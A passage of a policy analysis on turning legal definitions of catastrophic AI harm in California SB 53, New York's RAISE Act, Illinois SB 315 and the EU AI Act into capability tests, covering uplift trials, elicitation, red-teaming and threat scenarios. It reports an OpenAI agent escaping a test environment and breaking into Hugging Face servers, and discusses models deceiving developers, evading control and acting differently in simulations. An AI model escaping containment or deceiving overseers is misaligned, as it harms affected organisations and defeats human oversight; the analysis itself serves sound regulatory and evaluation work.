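# Turning Legal Definitions of Catastrophic AI Harm into Capability Tests

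## The laws, the duties they impose and the tests they rely on

Several governments now regulate the most capable AI models based on the worst harm those models could help cause. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all address "catastrophic risk", which is roughly a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of the kinds of harm listed in the law, such as expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that an AI commits without human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control. The European Union's AI Act addresses similar risks in different words. Developers have to assess these risks before any harm happens, and they rely largely on dangerous-capability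 evaluations, which test whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm.

The laws define catastrophic harm in deaths and dollars, while the tests score performance on tasks, such as answering 70% of a set of virology questions correctly or solving 12 of 40 hacking exercises. Testers can't release a pathogen to measure how many people it kills, so someone has to decide which scores are relevant to the harm defined in law, how high a score is worrying, and what must happen in response. Under the US state laws, developers make most of these decisions for now.

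### How the laws came about

California's legislature passed an earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill would have required developers of the most powerful models to run safety tests, undergo annual third-party audits and keep the ability to shut a model down promptly (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Critics objected to new liability for harms that AI causes and to rules that would have made cloud computing companies verify their customers' identities (Carnegie Endowment 2025).

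Its successor, SB 53, grew out of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which proposed an approach called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, describes the dilemma behind it, which is that lawmakers may entrench rules that do not work if they act too early and leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence they lack. Companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, design their own risk management and disclose what supports it, and public bodies check their claims. Newsom signed the act on 29 September 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026. FPF's *California's SB 53* reports that opponents argued even this lighter version could burden developers unduly and inhibit innovation.

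New York's original RAISE Act was stronger than California's law, but an amendment brought it closer. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The original prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", defined as 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. It also required a yearly independent audit. *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a comparison of the texts by the law firm Cooley, explains that the amendment removed the ban and the audit and replaced critical harm with California's definition of catastrophic risk. A developer with alarming test results would have had to defend its decision to release the model under the ban, whereas under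 a transparency law it has to summarise the results and follow whatever plan it has published.

Illinois's SB 315 brings back the audit in a narrower form. From 2028, every large developer must hire an independent auditor each year to check whether the developer wrote, published and followed its own safety framework. METR, which evaluates frontier models, points out in a July 2026 summary of the laws that the statute does not direct the auditor to assess whether the models are safe.

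The EU's AI Act applies to models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A Code of Practice explains how developers can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Meta declined, and companies that don't sign must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means. The Code's list of risks includes harmful manipulation, which none of the three state laws mentions.

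The main duties compare as follows, on the basis of the text of SB 53, METR's summary and Cooley's comparison.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | As in California | As in California | Developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations and deployed in the EU; the AI Office can exempt or add models |
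| **What they must assess** | Catastrophic risk, including risk from the company's internal use of its models | As in California | As in California | Risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation |
| **What they must publish** | A frontier AI framework, and a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model | As in California, with a more detailed framework | As in California, plus a summary and redacted copy of the yearly audit | Summaries of the framework and model report, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
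| **What they must report** | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger; summaries of internal-use assessments, normally every three months | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger; the same summaries | As in New York | The framework; a full model report before release; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
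| **To whom** | Office of Emergency Services; urgent incidents to a suitable authority such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; urgent incidents as in California | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General; urgent incidents as in California | European AI Office |
| **From when** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
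| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Similar to California's, plus $1,000 a day for operating without a current disclosure statement | Under Article 101 of the Act, 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In all three states, whether these duties apply depends on the computing power used to train the model and, for the heavier duties, also on the developer's revenue. They apply even without a worrying test result. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the computing total. A developer can usually work out both figures before running any evaluations. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions.

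### Thresholds that developers write for themselves

SB 53 covers test results through the frontier AI framework, the published document in which a large developer explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. AGORA's archive copy of the act, *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), lists ten subjects that the framework must address. One is "defining and assessing thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to identify models whose capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, so the company sets its own thresholds, in one tier or several. The act contains no list of evaluations, no pass mark and no rule about how hard the testers must try. The developer must describe how it uses outside evaluators and state in each transparency report how far they were involved. A company that involved none could apparently comply by reporting that, unless it had promised more in its framework.

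The legal force comes from the duty to comply with the framework. If a company's framework says it will not release a model above a certain level of biological capability without a certain safeguard, and it releases one anyway, only the Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty. The company can change that commitment without anyone's approval, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

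This arrangement gives developers an incentive to describe their tests vaguely. A court could tell whether a developer had kept a commitment to run a named trial with a stated cut-off, but would struggle to tell whether it had kept one to carry out "appropriate assessment of biological risks". The more precisely a company describes its tests, the more ways it has of breaking the law. Other provisions limit the problem, since even the vague developer must publish summaries of its assessments and their results, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk (honest and reasonable mistakes are exempt). But the legislature's own findings called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", and because developers choose their own tests, the summaries are mandatory but not especially standardised.

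ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, also objects that the act provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The counterargument is that nobody knew which tests to prescribe. John Bailey, in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The lack of prescribed tests also has a simpler political explanation. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international measures, finds that the most demanding state bills failed while modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice became law. The leading companies were already publishing frameworks with thresholds they had chosen themselves, and SB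 53 made the practice compulsory.

### What changed in the second half of 2026

OpenAI announced on 21 July that an AI agent had escaped from an isolated testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). An AI acting alone had carried out a cyberattack, which is a kind of conduct that SB 53 lists. Yet the state's position was that the event fell below the act's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). A break-in that injures nobody can fall outside all four branches of the act's definition of a critical safety incident. Two branches require death or bodily injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer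 in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law, as *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported in August. The state's Attorney General sued the company on 16 November. The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (Attorney General of California) cites the older statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance rather than SB 53. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

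Newsom has also signed two laws on auditing. SB 813 sets up a voluntary class of state-approved verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, from 2029. Neither requires developers to undergo an audit, as Moses notes. On 18 November the state published recommendations for a bigger change. As *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises them, the state rather than the companies should set baseline standards, independent testers should check models throughout training, development and deployment, and the state should have the power to order an emergency shutdown. If legislators adopted all this, the threshold that each company writes for itself would lose its central place, but for now SB 53 stands as described.

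Large developers must register under New York's act by 1 January 2027, and the state's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The state's new regulator can write further rules, including on reporting and publication, a power that California's agencies lack. Outsiders may see little of what the regulator receives. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that incident reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, as they are in California.

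### The main kinds of evaluation

The state laws let developers choose their tests, and the available methods differ widely in cost and in what they can establish.

The cheapest test is the question set. Testers give a model hundreds or thousands of questions, often multiple-choice, and a program marks the answers. With four options per question, random guessing would score about 25%, so testers compare the model's score with that baseline and with the scores of human specialists. A high score is good evidence of knowledge but much weaker evidence that the model could guide a beginner through months of laboratory work.

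In an automated task, testers give the model a goal and tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and let it take as many steps as it needs. A program then checks the outcome, for instance whether the model retrieved a hidden piece of text from a deliberately vulnerable server. Simulated environments extend this to a whole setting, such as a mock company network with defences, or a mock office in which the model has an email account, a job and an opportunity to misbehave. They can measure propensity, meaning what a model tends to do without being told to, as well as what it is able to do. However, a model may recognise the simulation and act differently because of it. Under SB 53, if a model deceives its developer during an evaluation designed to elicit deception, the deception does not by itself count as a critical safety incident.

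In a human trial, researchers randomly assign participants to two groups and give both the same task. One group may use the model, and the other has only the tools it would otherwise use, typically the internet. The difference in performance is the uplift. If 30 of 100 people succeed with the model and 20 of 100 succeed without it, the uplift is 10 percentage points, or a factor of 1.5. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about −2 to +22 points, so even a trial with 200 participants could leave open whether the model helped. The result also depends on the comparison group, because uplift may be large compared with the internet but small compared with last year's models. Which comparison is relevant depends on the baseline chosen for marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what people can already do.

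In expert red-teaming, specialists such as virologists or professional penetration testers spend hours or days trying to get dangerous help from the model, then write up their judgement of how useful and accurate it was. They can notice dangers that no one thought to put into a question set. But another team might reach a different verdict, and a written opinion is hard to compare with a numerical cut-off.

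All of these methods use proxies, measurable tasks that stand in for a harm that nobody can test directly. Every score also depends, sometimes heavily, on elicitation, the effort that testers make to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, extra training and computing time. Suppose a model solves a hacking exercise in 5% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − 0.95^*k*, or 64% for 20 attempts. A tester who runs the exercise once will therefore probably record a failure, even though an attacker who can try 20 times will probably succeed.

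The EU's Code of Practice partly regulates this effort. According to METR, the Code says evaluators should have adequate computing power, staff, information and access to the model, which may include a version with its safeguards largely removed. The Code recommends at least 20 business days of access before release. SB 53 has no equivalent, and this affects what a capability threshold means. A capability threshold is the stated level of ability at which a developer or a law requires further action. If a framework sets the threshold at a 50% chance of solving that hacking exercise, the model is far below it with one attempt and above it with twenty. Under SB 53, the developer decides how many attempts the threshold allows.

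## Breaking a legal definition into parts that can be tested

To find out whether a test result matters under SB 53, a developer has to start with one long sentence. In AGORA's copy of the act, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a company's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to mass casualties or enormous property damage in a single incident. During that incident the model must do at least one of these things:

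- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes public information, lawful federal activity and some harms that involve other software. The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition and exclusions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical", so one analysis works for all three states.

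A test measures what a model can do, while the definition describes a risk that something will happen. The thresholds in a developer's framework connect the two by identifying models whose capabilities "could" pose a catastrophic risk, so no one has to prove from a test score that a catastrophe will happen. But to set a sensible threshold, a developer needs to know which parts of the definition a score is relevant to.

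In a hypothetical trial, researchers randomly split 200 novices into two groups of 100 and give everyone a harmless laboratory task that resembles one step in making a biological weapon. Both groups can use the internet, but only one can also use the model. The success rate is 20% without the model and 40% with it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 8 to 32 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

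| Part of the definition | Evidence that bears on it | What no capability test can show | What the trial adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Foreseeable** | Threat scenarios, expert forecasts, past incidents, earlier test results | Whether a court would expect the developer to have anticipated the harm | Suggested: the developer now knows of one possible route |
| **Material risk** | Estimates of how often people attempt attacks and how often they succeed | How high a probability is "material" | Untouched |
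| **Developer's development, storage, use or deployment** | Release plans, security audits, records of internal use | Whether thieves will obtain the model | Untouched |
| **Materially contribute** | Comparisons of performance with and without the model | Whether a real attacker would have needed the model | Suggested: the model doubled success at one step |
| **More than 50 deaths or serious injuries** | Disease models, casualty figures from past attacks | How many people an attack would hurt | Untouched |
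| **More than $1 billion in property damage** | Insurance data, costs of past attacks | What an attack would cost | Untouched |
| **Single incident** | A scenario that explains how the harm would occur together | Whether a court would treat linked events as one incident | Untouched |
| **Expert-level help with a weapon** | Comparisons with human experts, trials with novices | Whether the help would lead to a working weapon | Suggested: the help is useful, but the trial has no expert group |
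| **Attack or crime without meaningful oversight** | Automated tasks, logs of human input, studies of supervisors | How closely people will supervise the model in use | Untouched: people did the work |
| **Evading control** | Simulated environments, incident records | Whether the model will escape control in real use | Untouched |
| **Exclusion: public information** | Searches for matching public sources | Whether a court would find two sources substantially similar | Suggested: the model gave help that novices did not find online |
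| **Exclusion: lawful federal activity** | Contracts and legal authority | Whether the activity is lawful | Untouched |
| **Exclusion: other software** | Repeat tests with the model removed or replaced | Whether the model's remaining contribution is legally material | Untouched |

No entry in the last column reads "shown" because the trial shows only that the model helps novices with this task, which is a proxy and not part of the definition. Establishing anything more requires either another kind of evidence or a legal judgement.

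### Likelihood and cause

Foreseeability normally covers what a developer should have anticipated as well as what it did anticipate. After a trial with worrying results, a developer would struggle to claim it didn't know its model could help. A threat scenario, which is a step-by-step account of how an actor or a model could cause a harm, would make that claim even harder. Reassuring results help the developer less, since they may come from weak elicitation or a badly chosen task.

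The word "material" is harder to apply because the act sets no probability threshold. A developer that estimates the chance of an attack at one in 10,000 a year can't tell from the text whether that risk is material. The act directs courts to construe it liberally, which may favour the broader reading in a close case.

This uncertainty also matters to the people who run the tests. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents when they report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk. The whistleblower chapter repeats its definition of catastrophic risk but applies it to all of a frontier developer's foundation models, which are general-purpose models of any size. A tester can therefore raise a concern about a model below the computing threshold.

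SB 53 does not define "materially contribute" either. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned guide to California's earlier bill, explained that judges would often look for a "but-for cause", meaning they would ask whether the attacker could have caused the harm anyway. In the trial, if the model hindered nobody, about 20 of the 40 people who succeeded with it would have succeeded without it. For any one of the 40, the chance that the model made the difference is (40 − 20)/40, or 50%, just short of the "more likely than not" standard that civil courts normally use. A court that asked only whether the model was a substantial factor could reach the opposite conclusion. "Materially contribute" sounds closer to this looser standard, but the text does not make clear which one applies.

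The contribution must also come from something the developer does, and storing the model counts. Thieves who copied a model from a badly protected server could run it without the developer's safeguards. A capability test can help show what they might do with it, but estimating how likely the theft is requires a security assessment.

### Scale and the single incident

Laboratory tests can't settle some questions about what counts toward the damage figures. Property includes intangible property, which presumably covers data and digital assets, but a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count. The act does not specify whether to count income that businesses lose while their systems are down. That income could be a large part of the cost of a cyberattack, so two analysts with the same scenario might disagree about whether the damage exceeds $1 billion.

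The single-incident rule could exclude a large fraud made up of many small thefts. Suppose a model acting alone tricks 600,000 people into handing over $2,000 each during a year. The total is $1.2 billion, but a court might treat each theft as a separate incident. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have covered this fraud more clearly. It included harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), written for a hearing on 16 July.

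Under the July wording, testers would have wanted to know how cheaply and reliably a model could repeat a modest crime. The enacted wording makes it more useful to know how much damage a model could do at once, for example by attacking many connected systems.

### What counts as expert-level assistance

"Expert-level assistance" could mean advice as good as an expert's, help that enables a novice to perform like an expert, or help that is useful even to experts. Testers can check the quality of advice by having specialists grade answers from the model and from human experts. The specialists should not be told which is which. To measure the effect on novices or experts, testers need trials with those people.

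The results may disagree because a model could give excellent advice that novices lack the manual skill to follow, or mediocre advice that still gets them past a common mistake. The invented trial has no expert group, so it can't show how close novices with the model come to expert performance. They would nearly match trained technicians who succeed 45% of the time but remain far behind technicians who succeed 95% of the time, even though the uplift is the same in both cases.

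A second committee analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) for a hearing on 11 September, describes all the listed kinds of conduct as things that previously "would have required expert-level knowledge". This suggests that legislators were mainly worried about a model that could substitute for an expert, which favours testing the quality of its advice and the effect of that advice on novices. But courts don't have to adopt a committee's explanation, and this one doesn't specify the level of expertise, which could be that of a doctoral student or a veteran of a state weapons programme.

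The phrase also covers the "creation or release" of a weapon, and creating a weapon takes different skills from releasing it. A model that helps with one laboratory step may be useless for dispersing the product. Results from biological tests also reveal little about nuclear weapons, where obtaining the material is a major obstacle that advice alone does not remove.

### When an AI acts without meaningful oversight

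Whether an AI acts without oversight depends on both the model and the people using it. In an automated task, testers can remove all human input and record whether the model still reaches its goal. Success shows that the model can complete the task without supervision, but not that users will leave it unsupervised.

Deciding whether human intervention is "meaningful" requires a further judgement. An employee who must approve 400 of a model's actions an hour has nine seconds for each. The log would show 400 human interventions an hour, though the employee could hardly have understood most of the actions. Another person might intervene only once, but at a point where they understood the plan and could still stop it. Counting interventions would misjudge both cases. Better evidence would cover what the supervisor could see, how long they had to decide and whether they had the power to stop the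 model.

The requirement also applies to cyberattacks, which leaves a gap. If a criminal closely directs a model throughout a billion-dollar attack, a human is supervising it, so the attack appears to fall outside the provision on AI acting alone. It would probably count only if the model also evaded someone's control. The July draft did not have this gap because its list of dangerous capabilities included the ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". Trials that measure how much a model helps human hackers would have been directly relevant to that draft. Under the enacted text, tests in which the model works alone are closer to the legal question, and the trials are mainly useful as early warning that a model may soon be able to replace the hackers.

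For the other crimes on the list, testers have to imagine that a human had done what the model did. Murder and theft normally require a particular state of mind. Testers can establish from a log that a model moved someone's money and then lied about it, but not that it intended to steal in the sense a criminal court would require of a person. A sensible reading is that testers can infer the crime from the conduct, though this isn't explicit in the act. The act also doesn't define "cyberattack", so testers can't be sure whether harmless but unauthorised access counts as one.

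The act does not define evading control, which need not involve a crime. Tests in simulated environments can show that a model is able to escape restrictions and sometimes that it tends to try. Escape is a catastrophic risk only if there is also a foreseeable route from it to mass harm. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes the loss-of-control provision as limited to evasion that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". In the statute, those words appear in the separate definition of a critical safety incident, where they apply to a model's deception of its developer. A developer that took its test criteria from the alert would add a condition that the law does not place on evading control.

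### Information that is already public

Under AGORA's text of the act, risk from information in a model's answers does not count if the public can already find that information in a "substantially similar" form somewhere "other than a foundation model". This exclusion largely determines what testers should compare a model with.

A model that only repeats a published manual adds little to what a library offers, and it would be odd to blame its developer for the contents. But models can also combine scattered papers, fill in missing steps and explain why an attempt failed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection contrasts a search engine, which might lead someone to information about deadly pathogens, with a frontier model, which can synthesise that information and guide the user. A tailored answer might contain only public facts and still not be available anywhere else in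 a substantially similar form.

An internet-only control group can't show whether the exclusion applies. In the invented trial, 80 of the 100 people in that group failed. They may have failed because no website offered the help that the model gave, or because one did and they never found it. In the second case, the model produced real uplift by supplying information that the law excludes. To find out which explanation is right, analysts would have to read the participants' conversations with the model, identify the advice that helped them succeed and search for public documents that match it. The exclusion probably applies if the advice repeats a public manual, but probably doesn't if the model pointed out a mistake in a participant's photograph of their equipment.

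The words "other than a foundation model" prevent developers from using each other's models as the baseline. A company can't invoke the exclusion because a rival's model, or one that anyone can download for free, already gives the same answer. Suppose the success rate is 20% with the internet alone, then 25%, 30%, 35% and 40% with four successive models. Each model adds only five points to the previous rate, but the last is 20 points above the rate with the internet alone. If every developer could use the previous model as the baseline, the success rate could double while each release appeared to add little.

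The state's expert working group, as the committee quotes it, framed marginal risk as a comparison with "prior technologies, such as risks from search engines". That supports a baseline without foundation models. Under this baseline, however, developers may have to take precautions that protect nobody, because if an equally capable model is already free to download, an attacker will use that one instead. This is a fair objection where models are interchangeable, and the phrase "materially contribute" may allow for this.

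This baseline is becoming hard to recreate because search engines now show AI-written answers and many web pages contain AI-written text. A control group that reads this material is already getting help from foundation models, so a trial may understate uplift relative to the baseline in the law. Testers can switch off or block AI search features, but they can't easily remove AI-written text from the web. The act also doesn't specify whether a web page written by a model counts as a separate source.

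The exclusion for other software is easier to investigate. When a hacking system combines a model with an ordinary vulnerability scanner, testers can rerun it with a much weaker model. If the results barely change, they probably came mostly from the scanner.

### How the wording changed

Legislators have tried several ways of connecting harm to capability since 2024, and each would have given testers a different task. The first version of California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), defined a "hazardous capability" as an ability to enable listed harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without access to a powerful model covered by the bill. Testers would have had to measure difficulty, which could mean time, money, skill or the number of failed attempts. In the invented trial, a novice would need an average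 of five attempts to succeed without the model and 2.5 with it, if attempts are independent and the success rate stays constant. The bill did not specify whether halving the number of attempts would be significant.

That version was demanding about elicitation. It counted abilities that would appear only after outside experts had fine-tuned or otherwise modified the model to demonstrate them, so testing the model as sold would not have been enough. For models that developers couldn't clear in advance, the safety protocol had to identify "specific tests and test results" that would reasonably rule out a hazardous capability, with a margin for safety. SB 53 has no equivalent of either rule. (The exemption for models shown to be safe was gone by the final bill, after the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* proposed dropping it.)

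By August 2024, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) had shifted its focus from capability to outcome. It defined "critical harm" as harm that a model "caused or materially enabled". This covered mass casualties from weapons of mass destruction, without giving a number; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes by a model acting with limited human oversight; and other grave harms of similar severity. Developers would have had to test whether a model posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling these outcomes, which requires evidence about attackers and safeguards as well as the model's abilities. For cyberattacks, the harm could result from a model "providing precise instructions", so expert grading of written attack plans would have been relevant alongside automated tests.

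SB 1047 also had a public-information exclusion, but it covered information that "an ordinary person" could reasonably access from sources other than a covered model. Testers would have studied what ordinary people can find, rather than whether a similar document exists somewhere. Smaller AI models could count as public sources, because the bill ruled out only covered models and their derivatives. SB 53 rules out every foundation model, so it is stricter on this point, although it is the later and generally milder law.

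The July 2025 draft of SB 53 again focused on capability, listing four "dangerous capabilities" separately from catastrophic risk: giving expert-level help with weapons, conducting or assisting a cyberattack, committing serious crimes with limited human intervention, and evading control. This version was probably the easiest to turn into tests, because a tester could first check whether the model had a listed ability and analyze the size of the harm separately. By September, legislators had merged the list into the definition of catastrophic risk, which now refers to a model "doing" these things rather than being able to do them.

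The committee's September analysis presents the changes as a response to the bill's opponents, and most of them did narrow the bill. They replaced "limited" human intervention with "no meaningful" oversight, removed help with cyberattacks, and added the public-information exclusion. But they also broadened the bill by lowering the casualty figure from more than 100 people to more than 50.

New York's original law, the State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), recognised only two routes to critical harm: a weapon of mass destruction, or a serious crime by a model acting with no meaningful human intervention. Help with a weapon could count even if it was below expert level or drew on public information, so a tester could have concentrated on whether the model materially enabled the harm.

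But if a human attacker used the model to cause harm, the developer was responsible only if its activities were a substantial factor, the attacker's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence, and better design, security or safety protocols could have prevented or reduced the harm. It would therefore have been useful to run the same dangerous requests against alternative safeguards and compare the results. The act also required developers to examine whether extra computing power or modification could increase the risk, and to record tests in enough detail for others to replicate them. The 2026 amendment replaced all these provisions with California's approach.

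### The EU's four risks

The EU's Code of Practice names areas of risk instead of setting a minimum number of casualties. Companies that follow it must always assess four risks (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation), as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. They must also look for other risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, says they must develop scenarios for every systemic risk they identify.

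The AI Act's underlying definition covers risks that are specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. It has no damage figure, single-incident rule or exclusion for public information. The invented trial would therefore be relevant to the Code's weapons category without a search for matching documents, although the company would still have to estimate the likelihood and severity of an attack. The cyber category includes help for human attackers, which California's definition largely leaves out. Loss of control is similar in both systems, except that a European company can't dismiss a scenario merely because it would injure fewer than 51 people.

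The state laws leave out harmful manipulation, so a model that covertly persuaded millions of people to change their votes, without killing anyone or taking their property, would match nothing on California's list. Manipulation counts there only as a means to conduct that is listed, such as a large fraud by a model acting alone or an escape from human control.

Testing for manipulation also requires different measurements. Google DeepMind (2026) describes an experiment that compares the attitudes and behaviour of people who receive no AI input with those of people whom a model steers, either explicitly or non-explicitly. A change of attitude in an experiment is a very indirect measure of damage to a society, and companies are still working out which scenarios to test. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that identifying such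 scenarios was on the agenda at the third meeting of the European Commission's taskforce of signatories.

Google DeepMind has also added an exploratory capability threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework. The frameworks that SB 53 makes binding concern catastrophic risks, so Californian officials might not be able to enforce a promise about manipulation under the act, even when it appears in the same document as the promises about weapons.

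## Choosing threat scenarios and proxy tests

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by the outcome of an incident, but a capability test starts much earlier, with a task given to a model. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) divides the path from a model's capabilities to harm into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For weapons of mass destruction, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Capability tests measure only the hazard. A developer has to work out how the hazard could lead to the event before choosing which capabilities to test.

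### From a legal harm to a task

The act doesn't specify an attacker, so the developer has to decide whose abilities the model might change. A model that helps a biology undergraduate get past a common laboratory mistake would be little use to a state weapons programme, whose staff already know how to avoid it. Trials with undergraduates and with experienced virologists can therefore produce opposite results for the same model, and both can be correct.

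The developer then writes the threat scenario, which describes what the actor wants, what money, skills and time they have, and when they would use the model. To be relevant to SB 53, the scenario must also result in harm that meets the legal definition, which excludes a poisoning that hurts ten people, however realistic.

Most scenarios are too big to test in one piece, so analysts split them into stages. For a biological weapon, these might be planning, obtaining materials, production, preparation for release and release. If 95 out of 100 novices can already complete a stage, a model can help at most five more of them, but if only five can complete it, a model could help up to 95 more. Stages that stop most people are bottlenecks, and a model that helps with everything except the bottlenecks adds very little to the danger.

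Analysts look for bottlenecks by studying failed attacks, interviews with specialists and the control groups of earlier trials. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect with money and trained scientists, tried in the early 1990s to cause mass casualties with biological agents and failed, which suggests that money and textbook knowledge were not enough. Once a model removes one obstacle, another becomes the bottleneck, so a new model can make an analysis out of date.

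The last step is to choose a proxy for each bottleneck. It has to be safe to run, and people should fail at it for the same reasons they would fail at the real task. In the invented trial with 200 novices, the harmless laboratory task is a good proxy if it demands the same manual skill as the dangerous one. If it is much easier, some people who would fail in the scenario will succeed in the trial.

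Developers' published frameworks show parts of this reasoning. Meta works backwards from outcomes, according to the excerpts in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). One outcome is the spread of known, medium-impact biological and chemical weapons to people with low or moderate skill. Meta's scenarios for it include small groups that can consistently carry out complex laboratory protocols, which is specific enough to design a trial around. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes a process of identifying the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and setting each threshold at the minimal set of capabilities a model would need. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) identifies scarce human expertise as a bottleneck. Its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons concerns models that can replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading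 specialists.

Some scenarios have no attacker, so Chin avoids the term "threat modelling", which implies that someone is making the threat. In a loss-of-control scenario, the model takes the attacker's place and the stages change. The model needs an opportunity, the ability to exploit it and some tendency to do so, and human oversight has to fail. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems therefore depends partly on how heavily people rely on an AI and what sensitive assets it can reach. A company could cross that threshold by giving an unchanged model more permissions, and no capability test would detect the change.

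The method's biggest weakness is that it tests only the scenarios someone has written, and a scenario the developer omits can still be legally foreseeable. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and found that most developers scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks outside their predefined categories. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, add that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

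### What four developers' thresholds cover

Nine of the twelve frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 contained capability thresholds. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since rewritten theirs, so the table below uses Anthropic's version 3.4, in force from 8 July 2026, and Google DeepMind's version 3.1 of 17 April 2026. For OpenAI, it uses the April version of the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the definition of the top cyber level that the company restated in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a rewrite was under way by August 2026, but OpenAI still applied the existing cyber threshold when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. For Microsoft, the fourth developer, the table uses the wording that METR recorded.

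| | Weapons | Cyber | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 53** | Expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | A cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight | Murder, assault, extortion or theft by a model without meaningful human oversight; evading control |
| **Anthropic** | Significant help for people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons with potential for catastrophic damage; separately, replacing top specialists in developing new ones | No threshold in this policy | Widely trusted systems that could plausibly carry out sabotage and so raise the odds of a global catastrophe; automation or dramatic acceleration of research |
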